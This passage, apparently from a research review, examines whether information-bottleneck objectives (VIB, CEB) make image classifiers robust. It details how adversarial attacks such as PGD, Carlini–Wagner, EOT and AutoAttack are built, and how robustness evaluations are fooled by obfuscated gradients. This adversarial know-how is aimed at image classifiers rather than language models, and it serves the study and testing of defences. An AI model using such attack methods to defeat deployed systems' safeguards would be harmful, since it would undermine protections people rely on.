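The hypothesis also requires brittle features to be poor predictors, because Fischer's criterion weighs features by how well they predict, regardless of how brittle they are.

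### An example with two features

Suppose the label Y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the input is two numbers, A and B. A is +5 or −5, and its sign matches the label 95% of the time. B is +0.01 or −0.01, and its sign always matches the label. An encoder could keep one bit, either the sign of A or the sign of B. The attacker may change each number by up to 0.02.

| Code | I(Z;X) | I(Z;Y) | Residual information | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
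|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign of A | 1 bit | 0.71 bits | 0.29 bits | 95% | 95% |
| Sign of B | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 | 100% | 0% |

A 5% error rate has an entropy of 0.29 bits, and subtracting that from 1 bit gives the value 0.71. The compression penalty is the same for both codes, so the code from B scores 0.29 bits higher on the information-bottleneck objective at every β. Yet changing B by 0.02 turns +0.01 into −0.01 and reverses every prediction made from it, while an attacker would need a change of more than 5 to reverse A.

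CEB also favours the code from B, which satisfies the Minimum Necessary Information criterion exactly, since I(X;Y), I(X;Z) and I(Y;Z) are all 1 bit. The code from A carries less than the full 1 bit of label information and has 0.29 bits of residual information, which CEB penalises. Keeping both signs doesn't help, because A adds 0.29 bits to the compression term without improving the prediction.

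This happens because mutual information doesn't depend on the scale of the input, while the attacker's budget is fixed in the input's units. If B is multiplied by 1,000, so that it becomes ±10, every information value in the table stays the same, but a budget of 0.02 is now too small to flip either feature. Pensia, Jog and Loh (2019), in *Extracting robust and accurate features via a robust information bottleneck*, make this point about the standard objective in general. It selects the same features whether or not the data has been squeezed along one direction.

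Adding Gaussian noise to the code doesn't give A an advantage over B. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 1 and the encoder's means are to be +2 and −2. The encoder can produce them by multiplying A by 0.4 or B by 200. VIB's penalty, measured against a standard Gaussian, is ½ · 2² = 2 nats for both codes, and the code from B predicts better.

In practice, the network could be more robust. With small initial weights, it would mostly learn to use A in the first gradient steps, because A's values are 500 times larger, and if training stopped early, it might never rely on B. But this robustness would come from the training procedure, not the bottleneck.

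### Brittle features in photographs

Ilyas and colleagues found that features like B are common in real images. They altered each training image slightly, until an ordinary network assigned it to some other class, and then relabelled the image with that class. Nearly all the new labels looked wrong to a person. Yet a new network trained on this set classified unaltered test photographs far better than chance. The small perturbations must therefore have contained patterns that also predict the label in ordinary photographs.

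Fischer draws on this work to motivate his hypothesis, but the work also gives a reason to doubt it. The bottleneck objective favors discarding a brittle feature if it predicts poorly or repeats what the code already contains, but not if it improves the prediction.

In *Distilling Robust and Non-Robust Features in Adversarial Examples by Information Bottleneck*, Kim, Lee and Ro (2021) used the bottleneck to find brittle features in a network, rather than relying on compression to remove them. They added noise to each unit of an intermediate layer and used a bottleneck objective to learn how much noise each unit could tolerate. Units that tolerated a lot counted as robust, and the others as non-robust. The separated features correlated strongly with the network's predictions on adversarial images. They also built an attack that amplifies the gradient of the non-robust features. The method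 sorts features by their noise tolerance, a measure of sensitivity, and not simply by how much they reveal about the label.

### What the objective leaves open

The compression term, I(Z;X), is an average over images, each weighted by how often it occurs. An attacker looks for the worst point within the perturbation budget around one image. That point is usually an image no camera would produce, so it has practically no weight in the average. An encoder can therefore have a low I(Z;X) and a high I(Z;Y) even if every image in the data has a misclassified neighbour within the budget.

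In *Learning Representations for Neural Network-Based Classification Using the Information Bottleneck Principle*, Amjad and Geiger (2018) say that a good representation should be informative about the label, compressed, easy to decode with a simple rule, and robust to small changes in the input. They argue that the information bottleneck objective covers only the first two properties, and support this with pairs of small networks that have the same objective value.

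One pair of networks takes two numbers, x₁ and x₂, as input. For class 0, x₁ lies between 0 and 0.5 and x₂ is practically zero. For class 1, x₁ is practically zero and x₂ lies between 0.5 and 1. One network outputs the sum x₁ + x₂ and puts the class boundary at 0.5. The other outputs x₂ alone and puts the boundary at 0.25. Both separate the classes, apart from a negligible overlap at the edge. But if x₂ is lowered by 0.05 for a class 1 input at (0, 0.5), the sum falls to 0.45 and the first network gets the label wrong. The second network also outputs 0.45, but this is still far above its boundary, so it gets the label right.

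Another pair of functions gives identical outputs for every input that occurs in the data and differs only between those inputs. The first rises gently from one class to the other, while the second jumps sharply just outside the range of the data. Any quantity computed from the data distribution, including every mutual information, is the same for both, but a small perturbation does much more damage to the second.

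The criticism is strongest for deterministic networks. Amjad and Geiger accept that noise in the representation repairs part of the problem, because the representation then preserves the label information only if the classes are far enough apart to remain distinguishable despite the noise. In the first pair, this favours the network that uses x₂ alone. However, noise added after the encoder can't favour the gentle function over the jumping one, because it acts on the same outputs in both. Amjad and Geiger attribute the successes of networks trained with bottleneck losses to such modifications, including the noise and the replacement of mutual information by bounds, and not to the information-bottleneck principle. They suggest that designing penalties to enforce the desired properties directly may be better.

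Korshunova and colleagues make a similar point about the losses used in practice, which don't penalize errors on perturbed images within the budget. Training can therefore put the class boundaries anywhere between the images. They also cite Cemgil and colleagues (2020), who studied the β-VAE, a related generative model with the same kind of compression penalty. Cemgil and colleagues attributed its lack of robustness to an objective that doesn't control the encoder outside the data, and found that adjusting β was not enough without also forcing the encoder to be smooth.

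### Two toy problems

It is hard to know which features of a photograph a classifier should use, so Korshunova and colleagues also tested VIB on two artificial problems where the right features are known.

In the first, the label is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The feature x₁ is uniform between 0 and 10 for one label and between −10 and 0 for the other, so its sign always gives the label. The feature x₂ lies between −1 and 1, and its sign matches the label only 90% of the time. The sturdy feature, x₁, is also the better predictor, which is the opposite of the example with A and B. The ideal code is one bit, the sign of x₁, so a classifier that compresses well should also be robust.

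VIB still relied on x₂ as well as x₁ when trained for 1,000 steps with a code of two numbers, and Korshunova and colleagues could fool it by shifting x₂ by 1 towards the wrong label. This shift would not have reduced the accuracy of a classifier that used only x₁. The appendix of their paper describes the test differently, as a fixed set of points from the sparse regions where x₂ disagrees with the label. They list the optimiser, the approximate objective and the competition between its two terms as possible causes, but don't decide between them. The encoder's noise may also contribute, because a noisy code gives the sign of x₁ unreliably when x₁ is close to zero, and x₂ then supplies useful extra evidence.

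This failure weakens the compression argument more than the example with A and B, where the objective itself was the problem. In this case the exact objective favors the robust answer, but the trained classifier did not learn it, even though the problem has only two inputs.

The second problem comes from Tsipras and colleagues (2019). One feature equals the label 95% of the time and its negative otherwise. Each of 100 other features follows a Gaussian with variance 1 and a mean of 0.3 times the label. Each is a poor predictor alone, but their average has a standard deviation of only 0.1, so its sign is right 99.9% of the time. An attacker who may change every feature by 0.6 can shift the Gaussian means to −0.3 times the label, and a classifier that relies on those features then misclassifies almost every input. The attacker cannot reverse the sign of the first feature, because that takes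 a change of more than 1.

Korshunova and colleagues thought one might expect compression to favour the sturdy first feature. VIB was more robust than a linear classifier in stochastic mode, though its clean accuracy was somewhat lower. It was no more robust in mean mode, which they called odd. The exact objective doesn't predict any gain, because one bit from the average of the hundred weak features has 0.99 bits of information about the label, compared with 0.71 from the sturdy feature. This is the same situation as the example with A and B, with the hundred weak features in place of B. The robustness seems to come from the sampling or the short training (200 steps), not from choosing the most informative bit.

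The attack in this problem is also debatable because, as Korshunova and colleagues note, it might change the true label. For a typical attacked input, the hundred shifted features favour the wrong label with log-odds of about 18, while the first feature favours the right one with log-odds of only 2.9. An observer who knew the data distribution but not about the attack would choose the wrong label. By contrast, adding faint grain to a photograph of a cat doesn't change its correct label.

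### Does the compression term track robustness?

If compression caused robustness, we would expect I(Z;X) to differ between robust and fragile networks. In *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning*, Westphal, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) trained a network on MNIST with a mixture of clean images and images altered by the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single step along the sign of the loss gradient. They used perturbation budgets of 0.01, 0.1 and 1.0. Training went normally at 0.01 and badly at 1.0, which is large enough to erase the digit. The standard compression term hardly differed between the three budgets. They also proposed an alternative term, which penalises information available from single pixels or from all pixels but one. It stayed high at 1.0 and fell quickly when training succeeded.

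This fits the argument that you can't tell much about a code's robustness from how much information it contains, but it's weak evidence. The network was an ordinary deterministic one with no bottleneck loss, and Westphal and colleagues varied the attack during training instead of attacking finished classifiers. Their alternative term tracked whether the network had learned at all. The estimates are also hard to interpret. In a deterministic network, the true I(Z;X) is infinite for most continuous inputs. Amjad and Geiger point out that on a finite data set it is the logarithm of the number of images, as long as no two images share a code. Westphal and colleagues got finite, varying values by sorting the outputs of the last hidden layer into 30 bins, so the result may depend as much on the bins as on the network.

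### Penalising sensitivity directly

Pensia and colleagues kept the bottleneck and added what it lacks, a penalty on how strongly the code responds to the input. They measure this with the Fisher information,

Φ(Z|X) = E[ ‖∇ₓ log p(z|x)‖² ],

where the gradient is with respect to the pixels and the average is over images and their codes. If a tiny change in the image makes a given code much more or less likely, Φ is large. The new objective is to maximise

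I(Z;Y) − β I(Z;X) − λ Φ(Z|X),

with λ as the weight on sensitivity. (They also study versions without the compression term, and versions that measure prediction by squared error.)

For a linear code with noise of variance 1, Φ is the sum of the squared weights. In the example with A and B, the encoder had to multiply A by 0.4 or B by 200 to put its means at ±2. Φ is therefore 0.16 for the code from A and 40,000 for the code from B, although both codes are equally compressed. The code from B carries at most 0.29 bits more information about the label, so a λ of 0.00001 is enough to switch the choice from B to A.

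Unlike I(Z;X), the new term has a direct connection to perturbations. If the attacker moves the input by a small distance ε, measured in L2, the KL divergence between the new and the old distribution of codes is at most about ½ε²Φ, with Φ taken at that input. For the code from B, a change of 0.02 allows 8 nats, and for the code from A it allows 0.00003. (The paper states this as an equality in every direction. With more than one input dimension it should be an upper bound, because Φ adds up the sensitivity in all directions.)

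From this, Pensia and colleagues derive a guarantee for a classifier that outputs its most probable label. Let the margin be the difference in probability between the top label and the runner-up. For any threshold m, the share of inputs whose prediction no perturbation of size ε can change is at least

(share of inputs with a margin above m) − ε²Φ/m²,

apart from a remainder that becomes negligible for small ε. The code from A has a margin of 0.95 on every input. With m = 0.9 and ε = 0.5, the guarantee covers at least 95% of inputs. For the code from B, the subtracted term is already about 20 at ε = 0.02, so there is no guarantee at all.

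They also prove that a limit on Φ implies a limit on I(Z;X). An insensitive code is necessarily a compressed one. The reverse doesn't hold, as the code from B demonstrates, and that is the gap in the case for compression as a defence. (Some theorems for HSIC, a kernel-based substitute for mutual information, also connect the penalty to sensitivity.)

A simulated problem shows how the penalty can lower clean accuracy while improving robustness. Two classes are centred at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and the first coordinate is much noisier than the second, with variances of 2 and 0.2. The most accurate linear classifier relies almost entirely on the second coordinate and is 99% accurate. An L2 perturbation of 1.1 reduces that to about 50%. As the penalty grows, the weights on the two coordinates become more equal. With exactly equal weights, clean accuracy falls to 91%, but accuracy under the same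 attack rises to 62%. If the penalty is too strong, the code contains only noise and the classifier can only guess.

Pensia and colleagues found the same pattern on MNIST. They attacked with FGSM at a budget of 0.1, from ten random starting points for each image. Without the penalty, a small network with two hidden layers had 2.6% accuracy under attack. With the penalty, robust accuracy rose and then fell, while clean accuracy declined throughout. Training with the penalty takes a lot of computation because it requires the gradient of a gradient.

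Like the compression term, Φ is an average over the data, so it can be low even when a few images are very sensitive. It also describes only the immediate surroundings of each image. An encoder that is flat at every training image but steep a short distance away has a low Φ, yet an attacker with a realistic perturbation budget can reach the steep part. When Pensia and colleagues switched to projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack of many small steps, robust accuracy was lower, although the relative gain from the penalty followed the same trend. They also report that even stronger attacks defeated the classifier.

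## How white-box attacks are built against these classifiers

A white-box attacker looks for the perturbation within the budget that raises the classifier's loss the most, using the gradient of the loss to decide which way to change each pixel. But the gradient describes the loss only close to the image, and it is also random if the classifier's code is noisy. An attack that ignores either problem can miss perturbations that cause errors.

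### From one step to many

Over a short distance the loss is nearly linear,

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + Σ gᵢδᵢ,

where gᵢ is the gradient for pixel i. An L∞ budget lets each pixel change by up to ε regardless of the others, so the sum is largest when every pixel moves by the full ε in the direction of its gradient. That is FGSM, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy introduced:

x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y)).

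The attack uses only the sign of each pixel's gradient, so a pixel with a gradient of 0.001 moves as far as one with a gradient of 10. The small gains add up over thousands of pixels.

FGSM applies the linear approximation across the whole budget. PGD takes shorter steps of size α and recomputes the gradient after each one:

x^(t+1) = Proj( x^(t) + α · sign(∇ₓL(x^(t), y)) ).

The projection, Proj, moves any pixel that is more than ε from its original value back to the edge of the allowed range, and keeps all values between 0 and 1. PGD usually starts from a random point within the allowed range.

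Suppose an image has two pixels, both at 0.5, and the budget is 0.1. Let u and v be the changes to the first and second pixel, and let the score of the right class exceed that of the wrong class by

m = 1 − 12u − 2v + 50v².

The classifier is right as long as m is positive, and the cross-entropy loss, ln(1 + e^(−m)), rises as m falls. At the original image, raising either pixel lowers m, so FGSM raises both by 0.1. PGD with a step size of 0.06, started from the original image for simplicity, also raises both at first. But at (0.56, 0.56), the slope of m with respect to the second pixel has changed from −2 to +4, so the second step raises the first pixel and lowers the second. This gives (0.62, 0.50), and the projection then moves the first pixel back to 0.60.

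| Point | Pixels | Lead m | Probability of the right class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original image | (0.50, 0.50) | 1.00 | 0.73 |
| After FGSM | (0.60, 0.60) | 0.10 | 0.52 |
| After PGD step 1 | (0.56, 0.56) | 0.34 | 0.58 |
| After PGD step 2 | (0.60, 0.50) | −0.20 | 0.45 |

FGSM fails here because it moves the second pixel too far, even though there is a misclassified input within the budget. PGD finds that input in two steps.

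### The Carlini–Wagner L2 attack

Carlini and Wagner's attack has no fixed budget. It looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. Yan and Yin (2025), in *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving*, give the problem for a target label t as

minimise ‖δ‖ + c · f(x + δ), with f(x′) = max( max over i ≠ t of Zᵢ(x′) − Z_t(x′), −κ ),

where the Zᵢ are the logits, the class scores before the softmax. (Carlini and Wagner's own L2 version squares the norm.) The function f is positive until the target class has the highest logit. With κ = 0 there is no further reward after that point, while a larger κ asks for a clear lead. The constant c sets the weight of fooling the classifier against that of keeping δ small. The attacker tries several values of c, runs an ordinary optimiser for each, and keeps the smallest perturbation that works. In the two-pixel example,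 the smallest one leads to about (0.582, 0.508). Its L2 length is 0.083, compared with 0.1 for the one that PGD found.

The attack thus gives each image a distance, the length of its smallest successful perturbation. Robust accuracy at an L2 budget ε is the share of images whose distance is greater than ε. With no limit on the perturbation, accuracy should be zero, since the attacker can replace the image with one from another class. Alemi and colleagues ran this attack with Carlini and Wagner's code and settings, which capped the number of iterations and the size of c, and reported accuracy with no limit on perturbation size. If their classifiers still labelled an image correctly, the optimiser had therefore failed, which can mean that small perturbations don't work or that the gradients were poor.

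### Averaging over the noise

A stochastic encoder gives a different code on every draw, so the gradient changes too. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) call these stochastic gradients in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. They handle them with expectation over transformation (EOT), in which the attacker optimises the average output over the noise. The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, so the attacker draws several codes for the same image and averages their gradients.

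Averaging over 12 draws divides the standard deviation of the noise by √12, or about 3.5. Noise weakens FGSM and PGD by flipping the signs of gradient components. Suppose the true gradient for one pixel is 0.5 and the noise is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1. One draw has the wrong sign 31% of the time, and the mean of 12 draws has the wrong sign 4% of the time. If the true gradient is 0.1, the mean of 12 draws still has the wrong sign 36% of the time, and the mean of 100 draws 16%.

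In 2016, Alemi and colleagues used 12 draws of the latent code to give the attacker a consistent gradient, so their results are not an artifact of attacking single draws.

More draws would have taken little extra compute. In a VIB classifier the noise enters after the encoder, so the attacker can run the encoder once, decode a thousand noisy codes with the small decoder, and send the averaged gradient back through the encoder once. This shortcut doesn't work against defences that add noise to the image itself, such as DiffPure, from *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022). DiffPure adds noise to the image, then removes it with an image-generating model, in the hope of removing the perturbation too. As the number of draws per gradient grew, DiffPure's robust accuracy under an L∞ attack fell and then levelled off at 5 draws. Under an attack that distorts the image's geometry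 it levelled off at 20, and under an L2 attack it hardly changed. It is safest to increase the number of draws until the accuracy stops falling.

The attacker's loss must also match how the classifier combines its draws. A VIB classifier in stochastic mode averages their probabilities, so the matching loss is the negative logarithm of the average probability, not the average of the negative logarithms. Suppose two draws give the right class probabilities of 0.9 and 0.001. Averaging the logarithms puts ten times more weight on the second draw, which is already wrong, while taking the logarithm of the average puts nearly all the weight on the first, which keeps the prediction right.

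In mean mode, the classifier predicts from the encoder's mean without adding noise, so a single pass gives the exact gradient. In stochastic mode, it samples the code, and the attacker can also increase σ to make the code noisier. A perturbation that works in one mode may therefore fail in the other, so the attack has to target the mode the defender uses. The CEB classifiers of Fischer and Alemi predict in mean mode, so expectation over transformation (EOT) does not help against them, and a failed attack cannot be due to random sampling.

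### Judging success when predictions are random

Suppose that after each of 100 attack steps, the perturbed image still gets the right label on 95% of draws. An attacker who checks one draw per step and stops at the first error will record a success 99.4% of the time, even though the averaged prediction is still right. Alemi and colleagues therefore judged success on the average of 12 draws, to reduce the chance that the attacker "gets lucky".

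Work on DiffPure suggests how much this matters. Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, save the final perturbed images and test them again with fresh draws. The earlier DiffAttack paper reported that its attack reduced DiffPure's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 46.9%, but when Du and colleagues re-tested DiffAttack's images with 50 draws each, accuracy was 61.6%. Their own attack, which computes exact gradients through the whole purification process, reduced accuracy to 42.8% under the same test. Using more draws per image also makes the result more stable. In three runs on the same 60 images, accuracy ranged from 48% to 58% with one draw per image and from 55% to 58% with 50.

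Testing a single draw can also make a defence look too robust. If an image fools the classifier on 30% of draws, the attack fails 70% of the time when tested on one draw, but only 3% of the time when the attacker can submit the image ten times. *DiffHammer* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) drew attention to this risk, and *DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2024) measured it using ten purified copies of each image. Under the same attack, DiffPure's robust accuracy was 17.2% if one misclassified copy counted as a successful attack, and 39.5% if the majority had to be misclassified.

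The appropriate score depends on how the classifier makes its predictions. A VIB classifier that averages 12 draws is close to a majority vote, so the averaged prediction is the one to test. If it decoded only one draw per request and the attacker could resubmit the image, the stricter score would apply. Talluri (2026), in the survey *AUTO-ART*, recommends at least 50 draws for evaluating randomised defences. Drawing that many samples takes little compute with a bottleneck classifier.

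Errors in the gradient code can matter as much as the scoring rule. Wang and colleagues' full-gradient attack left DiffPure with 36.9% accuracy under the stricter score, and Kassis and colleagues got 17.2% after correcting the gradient computation. The two groups also disagree about EOT. Wang and colleagues argue that averaging over all draws mixes conflicting gradients, so they concentrate on the vulnerable draws. With corrected gradients, this selective attack beat plain averaging on DiffPure by only 3 images out of 256 and did worse on another purification method.

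DiffPure's original robust accuracy was 70.6%. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) lists two later estimates of about 46%, both lower because better attacks were used against the same defence. Kassis and colleagues reduced robust accuracy to about 3%, even with majority voting, by replacing the L∞ budget with a limit on visible difference. *TARO* (2026) reports 0% for two similar purification methods under that attack. The 3% and 0% figures use a different threat model, so they can't be compared with results at 8/255.

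### When the loss is flat

Even an exact gradient can be useless. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, trace one common failure to the cross-entropy loss. For logits z and correct label y, its gradient is

−(1 − p_y) ∇z_y + Σ pᵢ ∇zᵢ, summed over the wrong classes i.

Every term shrinks as the classifier becomes more confident. If the right class leads by 30 logits, a wrong class has a probability of about e^(−30), or 10^(−13). Neural networks usually run in single precision, where the largest number below 1 is about 1 − 6 × 10^(−8), so p_y rounds to exactly 1 and the first term becomes zero. The remaining terms are around 10^(−13) and are easily lost in rounding. When the lead exceeds about 100 logits, they become zero too. The sign of zero is zero, so PGD leaves the pixel unchanged, and the image counts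 as robust even though the attack barely searched for an adversarial example.

Multiplying all the logits by 1,000 makes a classifier more confident but no more robust, since no prediction changes, yet it can remove the gradient. Croce and Hein tested a published CIFAR-10 defence whose gradient was zero for almost every pixel, and PGD was ineffective against it. Dividing the logits by a constant made the same attack much more effective. Neither the VIB loss nor the CEB loss limits the decoder's weights, so the top logit can far exceed the others in bottleneck classifiers too.

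A margin loss avoids the problem by leaving out the softmax:

max over i ≠ y of zᵢ − z_y.

It is positive exactly when the classifier is wrong, and its gradient doesn't shrink with confidence. Its value still depends on the scale of the logits, so Croce and Hein proposed the difference of logits ratio (DLR),

−( z_y − max over i ≠ y of zᵢ ) / ( z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎ ),

where z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest logits. For logits of 40, 10 and 5, the margin loss is −30 and the DLR loss is −30/35, or −0.86. If all logits are ten times larger, the margin loss becomes −300, but the DLR loss stays at −0.86.

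The same attack left an average robust accuracy of 54.0% across 43 defended models with the cross-entropy loss, 49.5% with the margin loss and 48.5% with DLR. On individual models, the margin loss left robust accuracy up to 21 points higher than DLR did, and never more than 5 points lower.

In stochastic mode, the average of the probabilities over the draws can also saturate if every draw is confident. Du and colleagues average the logits instead, which keeps the gradient from vanishing. But a VIB classifier uses the averaged probabilities, so the attack's success should still be judged on those.

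Some bottlenecks have no useful gradient. A vector-quantised bottleneck, like the one for radio signals mentioned at the start, replaces each code with the nearest entry in a fixed list. A small change to the input usually leaves the entry unchanged, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. Athalye and colleagues run the network normally on the forward pass and substitute a smooth function for such steps on the backward pass. Where a step roughly preserves its input, as rounding to a nearby entry does, the substitute can be the identity function. This gradient is approximate, so the attack often needs more iterations.

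### Restarts and step sizes

PGD can get stuck at a point where every small step lowers the loss, even if there is an error elsewhere within the budget. A restart runs the attack again from a new random point, and an image counts as robust only if no run finds an error. If each run has an independent 5% chance of finding an existing error, 95% of the images that have an error within the budget still look robust after one run, 36% after 20 runs, and 0.6% after 100. With a randomised classifier, more restarts also mean more chances that a random draw causes a misclassification, which is another reason to re-test the final images.

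The step size also matters. PGD jumps over narrow regions of error if the steps are too large and may never reach them if the steps are too small. Croce and Hein found that with a fixed step size, the loss usually stops improving after a few iterations, so taking many steps doesn't by itself make an attack strong.

Auto-PGD adjusts its step size as it runs, so the user chooses only the number of steps. It starts with steps of 2ε, the full width of the allowed range, and adds some momentum from the previous step. In a run of 100 steps, it checks its progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss. It also halves the step size if the best loss hasn't improved since the last checkpoint and the step size didn't change there. After halving, the search resumes from the best point so far.

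With the cross-entropy loss, Auto-PGD beat the best of six ordinary PGD variants on 32 of the 43 models. The exceptions were mainly models with obfuscated gradients, where a fixed step of 2ε worked best. Steps this large are nearly random jumps, which may work better than following a misleading gradient.

MultiTargeted, an attack by Gowal and colleagues, targets a different wrong class in each run. Suppose the correct class leads "truck" by 2 logits and "cat" by 3, and the attacker's budget allows reducing the first lead by up to 1.5 and the second by up to 4. An attack using the ordinary margin loss starts with "truck", because it is the runner-up, and may never switch to "cat". A run that targets "cat" finds the error. The attack is still untargeted overall, since any wrong label counts as a success.

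### AutoAttack

Different attacks fail for different reasons, so Croce and Hein combined four into a standard test, AutoAttack. An image has to survive all of them:

- Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss, in one run of 100 steps.
- Auto-PGD with a targeted version of the DLR loss, aimed at nine wrong classes in turn.
- FAB, a gradient-based attack that looks for the smallest perturbation across a class boundary, also with nine target classes.
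- Square Attack, which changes random square patches of the image and keeps the changes that help. It uses 5,000 queries and no gradients.

Croce and Hein applied AutoAttack to more than 50 models from 35 papers. In all but two cases the robust accuracy was lower than the original paper had reported, and for 13 models it was lower by more than 10 points. They recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences.

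AutoAttack also has a version for randomised classifiers, called Rand, which uses EOT. But *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) cites cases in which Rand was less effective than the standard version against purification defences, so it makes sense to run both.

For their strongest test of bottleneck classifiers, Korshunova and colleagues combined parts of AutoAttack with MultiTargeted. They ran Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss and then with the DLR loss, each with 5 restarts of 100 steps, followed by MultiTargeted with 10 restarts of 200 steps. The total is up to 3,000 gradient steps per image, compared with 20 in a common PGD test. The sequence they list omits FAB and Square Attack, so it contains no gradient-free attack. If gradients are unreliable, some errors may have gone undetected.

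### Checks for gradient obfuscation

In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) count more than thirty published defences that later analysis showed to be ineffective. Obfuscated gradients are a frequent cause. Athalye and colleagues found that seven of nine defences from a single conference depended on them, and defeated six of the seven completely and one partially.

They reserve the term "obfuscated gradients" for defences whose design necessarily hides the gradient, and speak of gradient masking when a network has merely learned to do so. Nobody designed VIB or CEB to hide gradients, but the effect on a robustness score is the same. Athalye and colleagues listed five warning signs, and Carlini and colleagues extended the advice in 2019. The main checks are these:

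| Check | Expected with useful gradients | Meaning of a different result |
|---|---|---|
| More steps | Accuracy falls, then levels off | If it is still falling, the attack hasn't converged and the score is too high |
| One step against many | PGD is at least as strong as FGSM | If FGSM is stronger, PGD is getting stuck |
| More restarts | Little change after the first few | A large drop means that most runs miss existing errors |
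| Larger budgets | Accuracy keeps falling and reaches zero without a limit | A plateau means that the attack is failing |
| ε = 0.5, with pixels from 0 to 1 | Accuracy is at chance or below | Accuracy above chance proves that the attack missed errors |
| Transfer from another network | Weaker than the white-box attack | If it is stronger, the model's own gradients mislead |
| Gradient-free attacks | They rarely succeed where the white-box attack fails | If they often do, the gradients hide errors |

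At ε = 0.5, the attacker can turn every image grey, so the true robust accuracy on ten balanced classes can't exceed about 10%. Korshunova and colleagues found that VIB classifiers scored above this level under FGSM, so FGSM overestimated their robustness. This doesn't by itself show that the gradients are obfuscated, because FGSM takes a single step of 0.5 using the gradient at the original image, and the linear approximation could fail over that distance for any curved loss. The same result from PGD with many steps and restarts would be stronger evidence of obfuscation.

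*Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) applied such checks to published defences. PGD with an unlimited perturbation budget failed to reduce the accuracy of one defence, Adversarial Interpolation, to zero. Both Adversarial Interpolation and another defence, Feature Scatter, had far higher accuracy under FGSM than under AutoAttack. According to the paper, a large gap of this kind is another warning sign because it suggests that the gradient at the original image points in an unhelpful direction.

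Gradient-free attacks need some care with noisy encoders. The simplest one draws random points within the budget, and Athalye and colleagues suggest 100,000 or more per image. If any of them is misclassified where PGD found no adversarial example, PGD has failed. Square Attack is more efficient, but it compares the classifier's outputs before and after each change, and in stochastic mode noise can hide a small improvement. Mean mode avoids this problem. Carlini and colleagues warned that randomised models were the most common reason for gradient-free attacks to fail, so a failed attack is weak evidence that a classifier in stochastic mode is robust. The attacker can reduce the noise by averaging the outputs of several queries. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) tested Square Attack with 1, 5 and 10 queries per iteration in its main experiments, and with up to 100 in additional ones. The averaged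 attack succeeded on almost 80% of images against one earlier randomised defence and on 70% against two others.

A defence that shows none of the warning signs may still have obfuscated gradients. Athalye and colleagues said that their list of signs might not cover every case, but later papers began to treat it as sufficient. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) argues against this practice for networks that inject noise, which include VIB.

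*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) tests a new randomised defence on CIFAR-10 with five restarts and five draws per gradient. At an L∞ budget of 8/255, the defence's robust accuracy falls from 79.8% after 10 PGD steps to 76.1% after 100, and the paper describes this steady fall as consistent with informative gradients. But later steps use fresh draws, so a longer attack also averages out more of the noise, and accuracy could fall in the same way even if five draws were too few. Increasing the number of draws while keeping the number of steps fixed would help tell the two explanations apart.

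## The robustness first reported for VIB and CEB

Bottleneck classifiers are considered robust mainly because of the 2016 VIB paper by Alemi and colleagues, Fischer's 2020 paper on CEB, and a larger CEB study that Fischer and Alemi published the same year. Later work, such as *The Supervised Information Bottleneck* (2025), still cites the CEB experiments as evidence of improved robustness. None of the three papers reports using random restarts in its attacks, and only Fischer's solo paper includes a check for misleading gradients.

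### VIB on MNIST

Alemi and colleagues compared VIB classifiers at many values of β with an ordinary network and one trained with dropout, which switches off random units during training. They attacked the first 1,000 MNIST test images. For each β they trained three networks and ran each attack three times. Every network labelled more than 98.4% of the clean images correctly, so differences under attack don't come from differences in clean accuracy.

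The first attack was FGSM, with budgets up to 0.5. The ordinary network's accuracy was about 5% at a budget of 0.35 and about 1% at 0.5. The dropout network did somewhat better, with about 16% and 5% at the same budgets. The VIB classifiers did better still, and their advantage grew with β. But Alemi and colleagues plotted this advantage as the ratio of each VIB classifier's accuracy to the baseline's, which can be large even when the VIB classifier's accuracy is low, if the baseline is close to zero. Five times the ordinary network's accuracy would be 25% at a budget of 0.35, but only 5% at 0.5, which is worse than guessing.

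It is also unclear how large these budgets were. Alemi and colleagues rescaled pixel values to between −1 and 1, and they don't say whether ε refers to that scale or to the usual one from 0 to 1. On the usual scale, any accuracy well above 10% at a budget of 0.5 would mean the attack had failed. On the wider scale, 0.5 is only a quarter of the range, so a higher accuracy could reflect genuine robustness. Korshunova and colleagues used the scale from 0 to 1 when they repeated the test.

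In either case, FGSM results are weak evidence of robustness. Carlini and colleagues point out that the inventors of FGSM proposed it to show that neural networks behave almost linearly, not as a serious test of a defence.

The second attack, Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack, is much stronger. Alemi and colleagues first used it to try to get ten handwritten zeros classified as ones, a pair they chose because people find these digits the least alike. Small changes fooled the ordinary network. Against VIB classifiers with a fairly large β, the attack often ran out of iterations without succeeding, and when it succeeded, it needed much larger changes. As β grew, the attack changed fewer pixels by larger amounts.

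They then ran the attack on the 1,000 test images, once with a random target label for each image and once without a target. The ordinary and dropout networks fell to 0% accuracy in both cases. The VIB classifiers kept a substantial share of their accuracy over a fairly broad range of β.

This was the most striking result in the paper, but it's hard to interpret. The attack has no perturbation budget, so a failed attack shows only that the optimiser stopped before finding an adversarial example. For attacks without a budget, Carlini and colleagues recommend reporting the size of the perturbations instead of the success rate. Alemi and colleagues did this for the ten zeros, giving the size as a multiple of the perturbation that fooled the baseline.

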